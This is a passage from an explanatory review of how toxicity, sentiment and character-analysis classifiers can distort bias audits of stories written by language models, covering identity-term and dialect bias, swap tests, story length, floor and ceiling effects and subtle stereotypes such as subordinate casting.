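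The news-site comments used to train martin-ha's model are also unbalanced. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 14% of those that mentioned women, 15% of those that mentioned men and 21% of those that mentioned transgender people. This problem is most likely to affect an audit whose prompts name the group, as in "a story about a Muslim girl", because the stories will probably repeat the word.

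Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything". Differences in false positive rates between identity words shrank by 29%, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help.

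Jigsaw used this method in Perspective API. On artificial sentences, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" rose from 0.43 in the first version to 0.91 in the sixth, and for "gay" from 0.57 to 0.84. But when Borkan and colleagues tested both versions on real comments, they found a clear improvement mainly in comments under 100 characters. Jigsaw had concentrated on comments of that length, and even a three-sentence story is longer.

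### Names and gender in sentiment tools

Sentiment scores can also depend on who a sentence is about. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested 219 systems entered in a competition on measuring emotion in tweets. They wrote 11 templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]", and filled in names or phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad" to make 8,640 sentences. An unbiased system should give the same score to two sentences that differ only in the person mentioned.

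Of the 219 entries, 36 rated overall sentiment, and the rest rated the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness. The results for the 36 were:

| Comparison | More positive for the first | More positive for the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| African American and European American names | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most systems that measured anger, fear or sadness gave higher scores to sentences with African American names. Most of the systems without a significant bias did poorly at the competition's main task of rating tweets, so the systems that did better at that task were not generally fairer.

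The average differences were small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the largest difference for a single pair of sentences was 0.34. Even a small bias can distort the results of a large audit. If sentiment scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, a shift of 0.03 is a Cohen's d of 0.12, which would be statistically significant 80% of the time in an audit with about 1,100 stories per group. A d of 0.12 is also almost half the gap of 0.27 that Baumler and Daumé found between assisted stories about Abby and John.

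VADER is less exposed to this problem because it ignores words that are not on its list. But the name of a heroine called Joy might raise her story's positivity score each time it appears.

Changing a name can shift a classifier's score even more in real sentences than in templates. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. A sentence's toxicity score differed by about 0.1 on average between the highest- and lowest-scoring names, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its sentiment score differed by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Depending on the threshold, roughly 10% to 40% of sentences labelled toxic could change label because of the name. Ordinary names such as Thomas and Rebecca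 probably have weaker associations. However, toxicity scores tended to change more in sentences that were not very toxic to begin with, and most sentences in stories are of this kind.

### Dialect and language

A classifier can be biased even if a text names no group. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, the original Detoxify model, on African American English and Standard American English. The African American English texts scored 1.8 times as high for toxicity on average and 8.8 times as high for identity hate. A ratio can make a small difference between low scores look large, but the direction matches earlier findings. If a language model writes dialogue in dialect only for Black characters, a toxicity classifier may give their stories higher toxicity scores because of the dialect.

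Part of this bias comes from the people who label the training data. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a test that found a similar problem in a newer kind of model. The reward models tested, which rate texts during the training of language models, were 4% less accurate on average on texts in African American English.

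A classifier can also score the same content differently in different languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective API. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English.

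Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation, which suggests that translation did not soften the tweets. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher than English ones. A few exact values made up more than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault in the model. *From One to Many* (2024) repeated the comparison with 50 toxic sentences and found higher averages for German and Portuguese. Scores can also be too low in languages other than English. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

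An auditor should therefore not use these scores to compare German stories with English ones. Comparing two groups within German is safer, because a constant shift cancels out in the difference between their averages, though not in the share of stories above a threshold. The shift is also not constant here, since it was largest for tweets with high German scores.

### Are newer classifiers better?

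The newer toxic-comment-moderator on Hugging Face has the same DistilBERT architecture as martin-ha's model but was trained on Wikipedia comments. Its developer tested it on 1,400 artificial sentences about 25 groups. The model flagged 12 of them (0.9%), all about gay, lesbian or transgender people. If the sentences were split evenly, with 56 per group, the false positive rate averaged about 7% across those three groups and was zero for the other 22.

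"The new manager is Gay" scored 0.818, while "The new manager is Muslim" scored 0.007. The maker attributes the high score to insults such as "that's so gay" in the training comments. Since the two models have the same architecture, their weak points probably differ mostly because of their training data. An auditor therefore cannot assume that bias affects the same groups in different toxicity models.

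Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, which screen text for harmful content. The test used hateful sentences and harmless ones with similar wording, such as a slur used as an attack and the same slur used in solidarity. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system distinguished the two less well than an individual native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages widened.

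### How unequal errors become a gap

The effect of such errors on an audit follows from a short formula. Let p be the share of a group's stories that are truly toxic, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate for that group. The share of stories that the classifier flags is

observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Suppose that 1% of stories about each of two groups are toxic and that the classifier catches 70% of them. It also flags 1% of the harmless stories about group A but 4% of those about group B:

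| In 10,000 stories | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 70 | 70 |
| False flags | 99 | 396 |
| Observed rate | 1.7% | 4.7% |

The audit would report almost three times as much toxicity in stories about group B, although the language model treated both groups alike.

When toxicity is rare, differences in false positive rates affect the gap far more than differences in misses. At a true toxicity rate of 1%, a 3-point difference in false positive rates adds 2.97 points to the gap, while a 3-point difference in true positive rates adds only 0.03. For agency, both kinds of error matter because both labels are common. Suppose half of the sentences about each gender are agentic and the other half communal. A classifier correctly labels 90% of the agentic sentences, but mislabels 20% of the communal sentences about men and 10% of those about women as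 agentic. It would then label 55% of the sentences about men and 50% of those about women as agentic. This false gap of 5 points is about as large as the 5.1-point difference that Wan and Chang found in human-written biographies.

Unequal misses can also hide a real gap. Suppose 2% of stories about group A and 4% of those about group B are toxic, and the false positive rate is 1% for both. If the classifier catches 80% of the toxic stories about A but only 40% of those about B, the observed rates are

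A: 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 2.6%

B: 0.40 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.96 = 2.6%

An audit could find no difference between groups even when the language model writes twice as many toxic stories about group B, because the classifier misses too many of them. This could happen with groups such as Jews, for whom martin-ha's model has a low BNSP AUC. Hartmann and colleagues likewise report that Perspective API misses hate against marginalised groups, including some whose harmless speech it flags too often. Checking only for false positives is therefore not enough. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can seem the most fairly treated when judged by false positives alone.

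### The swap test

An auditor can measure how names affect a classifier's scores by swapping only the names and pronouns in finished stories and scoring them again. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of test on toxicity classifiers. The paper's basic model gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02.

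For the stories about Thomas and Rebecca, the auditor would change "Thomas" to "Rebecca" and "he" to "she" in one set and do the reverse in the other. The average toxicity scores might be:

| | With Thomas's name | With Rebecca's name |
|---|---|---|
| Stories written about Thomas | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Stories written about Rebecca | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The original gap is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. Changing only the name and pronouns changes the score by 0.01, so the classifier's reaction to them explains a third of the gap. The other 0.02 comes from the rest of the text. Garg and colleagues averaged the absolute size of the changes, which measures how unstable the scores are. To explain a group gap, the auditor should keep the signs, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the group averages.

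The test would suit Baumler and Daumé's communion results because a classifier that treated "she" as a sign of communion would also score stories about the woman as more communal. Swapping the names and pronouns would show how much of each gap remains when the rest of the wording is identical.

Swapping identity words is harder in stories than in short sentences. "Her" may need to become "his" or "him", and a story may contain several characters of both genders. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) notes that earlier methods were mostly demonstrated on short texts or texts with one identity word, and proposes replacing several such words together. Other details may not fit after the swap, such as a pregnancy when the character becomes a man. In Garg and colleagues' example, Christians go to church and Jews go to temple. If the auditor changes only the religion,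 the sentence becomes odd, and its score may reflect the oddness.

A classifier is sometimes right to give different scores to two versions of a sentence that differ only in a name or identity term. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. Prabhakaran and colleagues likewise note that comparing someone to Hitler should not get the same sentiment score as comparing him to Gandhi.

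A classifier can also give two groups the same score and be wrong about both. Garg and colleagues trained one classifier with every identity word on a list replaced by a single marker, so swapping those words could not change its scores. It gave both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.61, rating two harmless sentences as probably toxic. Compared with the basic model, it had smaller differences between groups in the share of harmless comments it classified correctly, but larger differences in the share of toxic comments it classified correctly.

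Finally, a swap leaves the rest of the story unchanged, including any words that the classifier misjudges. If a model writes dialect only for its Black characters, changing their names leaves the dialect in place, and its effect on the score counts as a difference in the text rather than as classifier bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes research by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a text named their race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. A language model with that bias, used as a judge, could pass a test that swaps names or racial labels and still mark down a character for speaking in dialect.

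## Do the scores hold up on fiction and on long texts?

Even a classifier that treats all groups alike can score fiction wrongly. People commenting on a news article mostly speak for themselves, while a story may contain insults that its writer wants readers to condemn. The table lists five features of stories that can distort the scores. "Too high" and "too low" are relative to what a reader would conclude about the mood or the characters.

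| Feature | Example | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| A villain's insult | "You worthless fool," the duke told Rebecca. | Toxicity too high, if it stands for the story's own attitude to Rebecca |
| Violence in polite words | The duke thanked the miller warmly and had him drowned. | Toxicity too low, sentiment and communion too high |
| Irony | "Great plan," said Rebecca as the bridge sank. | Sentiment too high |
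| Several characters | Rebecca gave the orders while Thomas comforted the children. | Agency too low for Rebecca if the label is "communal", too high for Thomas if it is "agentic" |
| A mood that turns | They starved all winter, and in spring the ships came home. | Sentiment near the middle, too high for the winter and too low for the spring |

To find out how much such errors matter, someone has to compare the scores with human ratings of fiction. Researchers have done this for sentiment, but hardly at all for toxicity.

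### Sentiment scores on literature

Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts*, tested several tools on 6,300 sentences and lines of verse by Ernest Hemingway, Sylvia Plath, Hans Christian Andersen and the writers of Danish hymns. They also used EmoBank, a collection of rated sentences from fiction, letters, blogs and other sources. One of the tools was VADER. Another was a multilingual relative of the TweetNLP model that Baumler and Daumé used. These are some of the rank correlations with people's ratings:

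| Text | VADER | Twitter model | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemingway's prose | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Plath's poetry | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| EmoBank fiction | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| EmoBank letters | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| EmoBank blogs | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The Twitter model did better than VADER on all five kinds of text, which supports using a model of this type for stories. But its scores matched human judgments less closely on fiction than on letters or blogs.

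A correlation of 0.57 may seem close to human level, because the people who rated Hemingway's sentences correlated at only 0.62 with each other. However, the tools had an easier target, the average of two people's ratings, in which some individual quirks cancel out. If the two raters' errors were independent, a perfect tool would correlate with that average at about

√(2 × 0.62 / (1 + 0.62)) = 0.87

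Lyngbaek and colleagues explain that literature often evokes feelings through concrete objects and events instead of emotional words. For example, "She still set two places at the table" is a sad sentence that contains no sad words.

The way they converted the Twitter model's output may also have reduced accuracy. They used the probability of the most likely label as the score, with a minus sign for "negative", and gave every sentence labelled "neutral" a score of exactly 0, so the scores clustered at zero and at the two extremes. Subtracting P(negative) from P(positive), which they did not test, would preserve some differences between neutral sentences. Those differences matter to an auditor if one group's stories are only slightly gloomier than another's.

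Their own method, the concept vector, avoids the three labels. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers average the embeddings of sentences that people rated as clearly positive, do the same for clearly negative ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, v, that points from negative to positive. After scaling v to length 1, they score a new sentence with embedding e by how far it lies in that direction:

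sentiment = e · v

In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sentiment vector learned from one kind of text works on another. A vector built from Facebook posts had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings of literary texts, almost as high as the 0.66 for a vector built from the literary texts themselves. A tool that learns sentiment from social media can therefore still score fiction almost as well as one that learns it from fiction.

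All these results are for single sentences by human writers. They do not show how well any of the tools can score the mood of a whole story, or of a story by a language model.

### Toxicity scores on films, books and chatbots

No published study seems to have compared martin-ha's model, Detoxify or Perspective API with human labels on a sample of novels or short stories. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of text and, in some cases, from other classifiers.

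For *How Hateful are Movies?*, von Boguszewski, Moin and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers label 10,688 subtitles from six films. The workers found 84% of them normal, 13% offensive and 3% hateful. Classifiers trained on social media or news comments then labelled the same subtitles, with these F1 scores:

| Classifier | Normal | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, off the shelf | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
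| BERT trained on tweets | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| BERT trained on Fox News comments | 0.89 | no such label | 0.39 |

The BERT model trained on tweets did as well on films as on other tweets, with an average F1 of 0.77 on films and 0.76 on tweets. The one trained on comments from the Fox News website did worse on films, where its F1 for hate was 0.39, compared with 0.51 on other comments. Martin-ha's model was also trained on comments from news sites, but on up to 180,000 of them instead of about 1,500, so its accuracy might drop less on fiction.

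The labels apply to individual lines, not to a film's attitude. The films with the largest shares of hateful lines were *Django Unchained* (7%) and *BlacKkKlansman* (5%), whose heroes fight racists. A classifier that labelled every line correctly would rank these two anti-racist films as the most hateful of the six. An audit of stories could likewise rank a language model as more hateful because it often wrote about Black characters who stand up to racism.

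Books tend to get high toxicity scores. Gehman and colleagues ran Perspective API on 100,000 sentences from the Toronto Books Corpus, a training set for an early GPT model, and reported high levels of toxicity. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, mention that books in another training collection had a higher average score than news or Wikipedia. Novels may contain more rude language, or Perspective may score them too high. Telling which would require human labels for the same sentences.

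Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, give some reason to suspect that classifiers score fiction wrongly. When they ran a classifier trained on web text on old books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries, it generalised very poorly. It tended to give higher scores to texts with many capital letters, and it gave too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army". Scanning errors and old-fashioned language could explain part of the problem, but a modern war story would also contain both words, so its score could be wrong too.

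Rauh and colleagues doubt that Perspective's scores are meaningful for generated text that differs substantially from its training comments in length, topic or style. They also note that Perspective's definition of toxicity concerns harm to readers, who might leave a discussion, whereas many tests of language models concern harm to the people a text describes. They base their argument on how the tool works, not on measurements of its errors.

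*Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) measured the classifiers' errors on messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. Three of the researchers labelled 950 sentences, and the majority label was used for each. Perspective had a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.64. For every 100 sentences the researchers labelled toxic, it flagged 64, along with about 57 harmless ones. One false alarm was "no, it doesn't. it just makes you look silly." ToxicBert, apparently Detoxify's original model, had a similar recall (0.65) but a precision of only 0.43.

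Si and colleagues considered Perspective accurate enough for their purpose of finding out what makes chatbots respond offensively. Comparing groups requires more accuracy, because so many false alarms could hide a gap of a few points. Short chatbot replies also resemble comments more than stories do, so these figures may overstate Perspective's accuracy on fiction.

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, tested a different tool on longer fiction. They ran OpenAI's moderation system on real television scripts and on scripts written by GPT. It flagged about 69% of the 81 real scripts and 18% of the generated ones. Some flagged scripts had only a PG rating, according to Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity*. Many flags may have been correct under OpenAI's rules, since crime series contain violence, but a tool that flags most professional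 television is little help in judging how a script treats a particular character.

Classifying fiction is hard even for models trained on it. Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Warnings*, trained models to predict whether a fan fiction story carried its author's warning about violence, and got F1 scores between 0.585 and 0.798. Qiao and Pope (2022), in *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, predicted content ratings with poor accuracy when there were several levels and better accuracy when there were only two. They suspect that writers had misrated some of their own stories. Both studies concern suitability for readers, so neither tests toxicity scores.

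### Long stories

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. 501 characters is roughly 90 words, so the API would ignore about 40% of a 150-word bedtime story. Martin-ha's model can process somewhat under 400 words, and an auditor's software may drop any text beyond that.

Cutting stories off at a classifier's length limit can create a false gap in sentiment scores. Many stories begin with trouble and end with relief. If Rebecca's stories fit within the limit and Thomas's do not, only Thomas's lose their happy endings, and his average sentiment score will be too low.

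An auditor can avoid the limit by splitting each story into sentences, scoring them separately and combining the scores, but the result depends on how the scores are combined. If five sentences have toxicity scores of 0.02, 0.02, 0.90, 0.02 and 0.04, the mean is 0.20 and the maximum is 0.90. Adding five more sentences that score 0.02 each lowers the mean to 0.11 but leaves the maximum at 0.90. Using the mean can therefore hide a single vicious insult in a long story, while using the maximum can make that story look as bad as one full of such insults.

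Splitting also removes context. Rauh and colleagues give the example "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." The second sentence sounds like a call for murder unless the reader knows that "they" are experiments. Scoring the whole story at once preserves this context, if the story fits within the classifier's input limit. But a classifier trained on comments may handle long texts poorly, and Rauh and colleagues say a long text might score as toxic because of one word that is harmless in context.

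The maximum has a further problem, which is that each sentence is another chance for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and the auditor counts a story as toxic when at least one sentence is flagged, the share of harmless stories flagged is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of sentences:

| Sentences per story | Harmless stories flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
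| 20 | 18% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 60 | 45% |

If a language model writes 20 sentences about Thomas and 30 about Rebecca, the audit will show an 8-point gap in toxicity even though every story is harmless. To keep false alarms to 1% of 30-sentence stories, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.03% of sentences. Martin-ha's model has an estimated false positive rate of 2.5% on comments, and at that rate it would flag 53% of harmless 30-sentence stories.

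The formula assumes that false alarms occur independently. In real stories they probably cluster, for instance because a word that triggers the classifier appears several times. Fewer stories would then contain a false alarm than the formula predicts, but longer stories would still be more likely to contain one.

The maximum rule resembles the measures from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which use the worst of 25 continuations. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes these continuations as 20 tokens long. Every prompt gets the same number of short continuations, so length can't favour one group. Stories vary in length, so the share of sentences flagged is a safer way to compare groups. In the example above, that share would be 1% for both Thomas and Rebecca.

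Even the mean sentiment over sentences hides how the mood changes during a story. A story whose sentences score −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 has the same mean as one in which every sentence scores 0. Literary researchers often trace a "sentiment arc", the rise and fall of the mood over a story. An auditor could do a simple version of this by comparing the first and last thirds of the stories, which would show whether one group gets happy endings less often.

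### Scoring one character

A story's score doesn't measure how any one character behaves or is treated. "Thomas called Rebecca a fool" and "Rebecca called Thomas a fool" contain the same words, so a toxicity classifier will probably give them similar scores. In an audit of stories about Rebecca, either sentence would raise the group's average, although she is the victim in the first and the aggressor in the second. Hartmann and colleagues make a related criticism of Perspective API, which receives no information about who is speaking or to whom.

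Scoring only the sentences about Rebecca would remove scenery and scenes without her, but some of the remaining sentences would still contain two people.

A program can also infer each character's qualities. An older method uses COMET, a language model trained on common-sense knowledge. From "Alice gave Bob a cup of coffee", it might infer that Alice is generous, kind and thoughtful. But COMET can only handle sentences that describe simple events, and it does not use the rest of the story.

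Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Show, Don't Tell*, tested whether large language models could do better. They had GPT and Claude models write 2,000 stories with up to five characters each. The instructions specified whether each character should have low, neutral or high intellect, attractiveness and power, and said to show this through actions without using words such as "clever" or "weak". Automatic and human checks removed stories that broke the rules. Google's Gemini then analysed the characters in one of three ways:

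- It listed words describing the character after reading one sentence at a time.
- It listed such words after reading the whole story.
- It read the whole story and chose "low", "neutral" or "high" directly.

For the first two methods, GPT-4 converted the word lists into the three labels. Choosing labels directly was the most accurate method for all three qualities, followed by word lists from whole stories, word lists from single sentences, and the COMET method. This is good evidence that context helps to reveal what a character is like. However, language models wrote the stories with instructions to portray the characters in a certain way, so portrayals in other fiction may be harder to recognise.

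Adding characters reduced the accuracy of the sentence-based methods more than that of the whole-story methods. Adding sentences reduced the accuracy of the whole-story methods more, perhaps because a long story contains more details to weigh up. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method tested on short stories with two characters will work equally well on a long story with five.

Two of the qualities, intellect and power, are close to parts of agency. Intellect resembles ability, and Jaipersaud and colleagues define power as a character's influence, control or authority. They did not test communion, but they say their method could be adapted to other qualities, such as emotional depth.

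The direct method was the most accurate but also the least consistent across groups. The original stories did not reveal the characters' gender, race or religion, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had a language model add these details and then repeated the test. The direct method's accuracy on power fell by about 6% when characters were made women, with no such drop when they were made men. With only about 300 cases per category, the true difference could be noticeably smaller or larger.

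After the details were added, the most common new mistake across all groups was labeling a low-power character as neutral. If the method makes this mistake more often with women, auditors will miss some powerless women and might conclude that the language model portrays men as powerless more often.

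## Which harms do low toxicity and positive sentiment hide?

Language models now write mostly polite and cheerful stories, which makes the stories harder to audit with toxicity and sentiment scores. If nearly every story gets the same score, auditors cannot use it to tell how the stories differ. A story can also stereotype or belittle a group without using any rude or gloomy words.

### The floor

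*Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral to write 5,531 bedtime stories for children of different genders, nationalities, ethnicities and religions. Perspective API gave the stories an average toxicity of 0.06, lower than the 0.10 average for the deliberately neutral sentences tested in *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023).

The scores are so close to the bottom of the scale that no model or group can score much lower than another, which researchers call a floor effect.

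Counting flagged stories instead of averaging scores doesn't help much. Suppose a model writes openly abusive stories about one group 0.2% of the time and about another 0.4% of the time. With 1,000 stories per group, even a perfect classifier would flag about two and four, and chance alone often produces such a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p and q, an auditor needs roughly this many stories per group:

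n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

For 0.2% and 0.4%, n is about 11,700. For 10% and 20%, which is also a doubling, it is about 200.

### The ceiling

By contrast, VADER and TweetNLP's sentiment model can both bunch cheerful stories near the top of the scale. If stories about two groups both score 0.98 out of 1, one group's stories may still be much happier than the other's, but the scale has almost no room to show the difference.

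Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, measured how positive an older model's stories were. They took about 97,000 story ideas from a Reddit forum and 272,600 stories that people had written from them, and had GPT-3.5 write 206,226 more. A program inferred the protagonist's qualities and scored them on several dimensions, including valence (how positive they are) and power. The table gives averages for third-person stories. Zero is the average over all stories, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

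| Protagonist's qualities | People, male | People, female | GPT-3.5, male | GPT-3.5, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.43 | −0.38 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Power | −0.38 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.33 | −0.13 |

GPT-3.5's protagonists were about 0.8 standard deviations more positive than those written by people. Their valence scores also varied about 30% less, which leaves less room for groups to differ. The averages are closer to a ceiling, though not at one. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the shift may be larger or smaller in current models. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did not score sentiment in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, but they report that the stories GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 wrote about older adults often ended positively.

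The table also shows that an auditor who measures only sentiment can be misled. GPT-3.5 gave its heroines slightly higher valence scores than its heroes but lower power scores, and the power gap (0.15) was about twice as large as in stories written by people (0.07). Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz checked their method on single words, where its valence scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, but they did not check whether the scores for whole stories match what readers perceive.

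### Compliments and kindness

A stereotype can consist entirely of compliments. In *Biased Tales*, the qualities that correlated most with an African American parent in the prompt were "heritage", "proud", "connected" and "strong". For Asian parents they included "wise", "noble" and "kind". None of these words would lower a story's sentiment score. One proud and strong heroine does no harm, but when a model keeps giving the same few virtues to characters from one group, children from that group get a narrow choice of characters.

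*Marked Personas* (2023) presents a way to find such words without deciding in advance what to look for. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe an imagined person from a particular group, then compared descriptions of "marked" groups, whose identity speakers usually mention, with descriptions of "unmarked" groups, which speakers treat as the default. Words unusually common in descriptions of a marked group show what the model adds when a prompt names that group. The two models' descriptions contained more stereotypes than descriptions people wrote from the same prompts.

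Rooein and colleagues looked for stereotypes in how the bedtime stories described their protagonists. Two people listed the protagonist's attributes in 1,000 stories, and GPT-4o did so for the rest. Attributes about appearance were 55% more common for girls than for boys. "Hair" and "gentle" were among the words most associated with daughters, and "adventurous", "hero" and "brave" with sons. These associations were weak, with correlations of at most 0.14, so many individual stories did not fit the pattern.

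Together, however, these differences let a simple neural network guess from the text whether the prompt had said "daughter", "son" or "child". It was right 58% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing the most common answer. Rooein and colleagues had first removed the words "girl", "boy" and "child", but names such as Lily may account for some of the network's accuracy. The stories still clearly differed by gender, despite their low average toxicity of 0.06.

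Rooein and colleagues treat the low toxicity as evidence that the stories are safe for children, but add that the stories may still contain implicit bias that an inattentive parent would miss. The concern is that girls hear more about how they look than boys do, even though describing a girl's hair isn't harmful in itself.

Kindness can also belittle people, as when someone treats older people warmly but assumes that they are less capable and need help, which psychologists call benevolent ageism. To look for it, Sojib and colleagues had their three models write stories of about 500 words on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking and making friends. The prompts asked for a story "for" an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person, and each model answered each prompt three times, for a total of 594 stories. Another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then recorded the protagonist's age,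 who solved the main problem and who helped.

Younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories for older adults, while people of the protagonist's own age helped in only 8%. Older protagonists solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the models portray older people as helped by the young than that they portray them as helpless.

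The researchers also read many of the stories and found praise that depends on low expectations. The paper takes its title from a sentence in which Margaret is eager to make a change "despite her age". In another story, an automated refrigerator announces, "I have locked the protein drawer for your protection." Neither sentence contains an insult, and the first is cheerful.

Sojib and colleagues argue that sentiment and toxicity scores may miss such portrayals. The wording of the stories makes this plausible, but they ran neither kind of classifier. They also acknowledge that a model could have taken "for an older adult" to describe the reader instead of the protagonist.

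### Left out, or cast as the one who needs help

Audits usually name a group in the prompt and collect the same number of stories about each group, so they cannot show which groups a model leaves out when the prompt names none. *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, by Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, used prompts that mentioned no race, gender or sexual orientation. Five models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, each wrote 1,000 stories per prompt for 100 prompts. The 500,000 stories were about school, work and relationships in the United States.

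To measure omission, the researchers compared the characters with the US population:

representation ratio = share of characters from a group / share of the population from that group

Race was estimated from first names, using the share of people with each name who belong to each racial group. Between 71% and 84% of the characters were White, depending on the model and setting. Characters with non-binary pronouns appeared about a tenth as often as their group's size would suggest (a median ratio of 0.10, where 1 means proportional representation).

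The ratios may understate how much the stories omit some groups. A common name such as John counts mostly as White but adds a small fraction to every other group. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders reached a ratio of 0.66 in workplace stories, although the models used almost no names typical of them.

Half of the prompts had two roles with unequal power, such as a star student who tutors a struggling one. For these, the researchers calculated a second ratio:

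subordination ratio = share of a group in the weaker role / share of the group in the stronger role

The counts for four names in the school stories show how uneven the casting was. The first column comes from prompts without unequal roles.

| Name | No unequal roles | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
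| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |

The models rarely named a character Maria unless she was struggling. Maria was the struggling student 37 times as often as the star student, while Sarah was the star almost twice as often as the struggling student.

The stories are kind in tone. In one by Claude 2.0, John patiently tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her native language. By the end she is excelling. In a workplace story by Google's PaLM 2, a new employee, Priya, is grateful to John for his help and becomes a valuable colleague. Shieh and colleagues note that "grateful" could count as positive sentiment in isolation. But in the workplace stories, Priya appeared 490 times in the weaker role and never in the stronger one.

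Subordination also varies with the setting. Asian women had a subordination ratio of 0.45 in school stories, where they were more often the star, and 3.75 in workplace stories. If an auditor pooled the two settings, part of the bias would cancel out.

Models also have a default age. When Sojib and colleagues asked models for a story for "a person", the protagonists had a median age of 30, and only 6% were between 40 and 59. Of the 198 stories, 15 had a protagonist aged 60 or over, and Gemini wrote all 15.

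### Stereotypes that no single story contains

A toxicity or sentiment classifier scores one text at a time. A single story about a non-binary painter contains nothing for it to flag, and a reader would probably find nothing wrong with the story either. The stereotype appears only when a model makes non-binary characters artists in story after story.

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, searched for such patterns in more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in 10 languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the protagonist, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as finding a job. The model had to invent the rest. Three language models then extracted each protagonist's profile, including education, religion and occupation, and the researchers tested which attributes occurred together more often than chance would explain. They also required a minimum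 strength, called lift:

lift = share with attribute B among protagonists with attribute A / share with B among all protagonists

If 10% of all protagonists work in the arts but 29% of non-binary ones do, the lift is 2.9. The researchers found 1,580 associations with a lift of at least 2.

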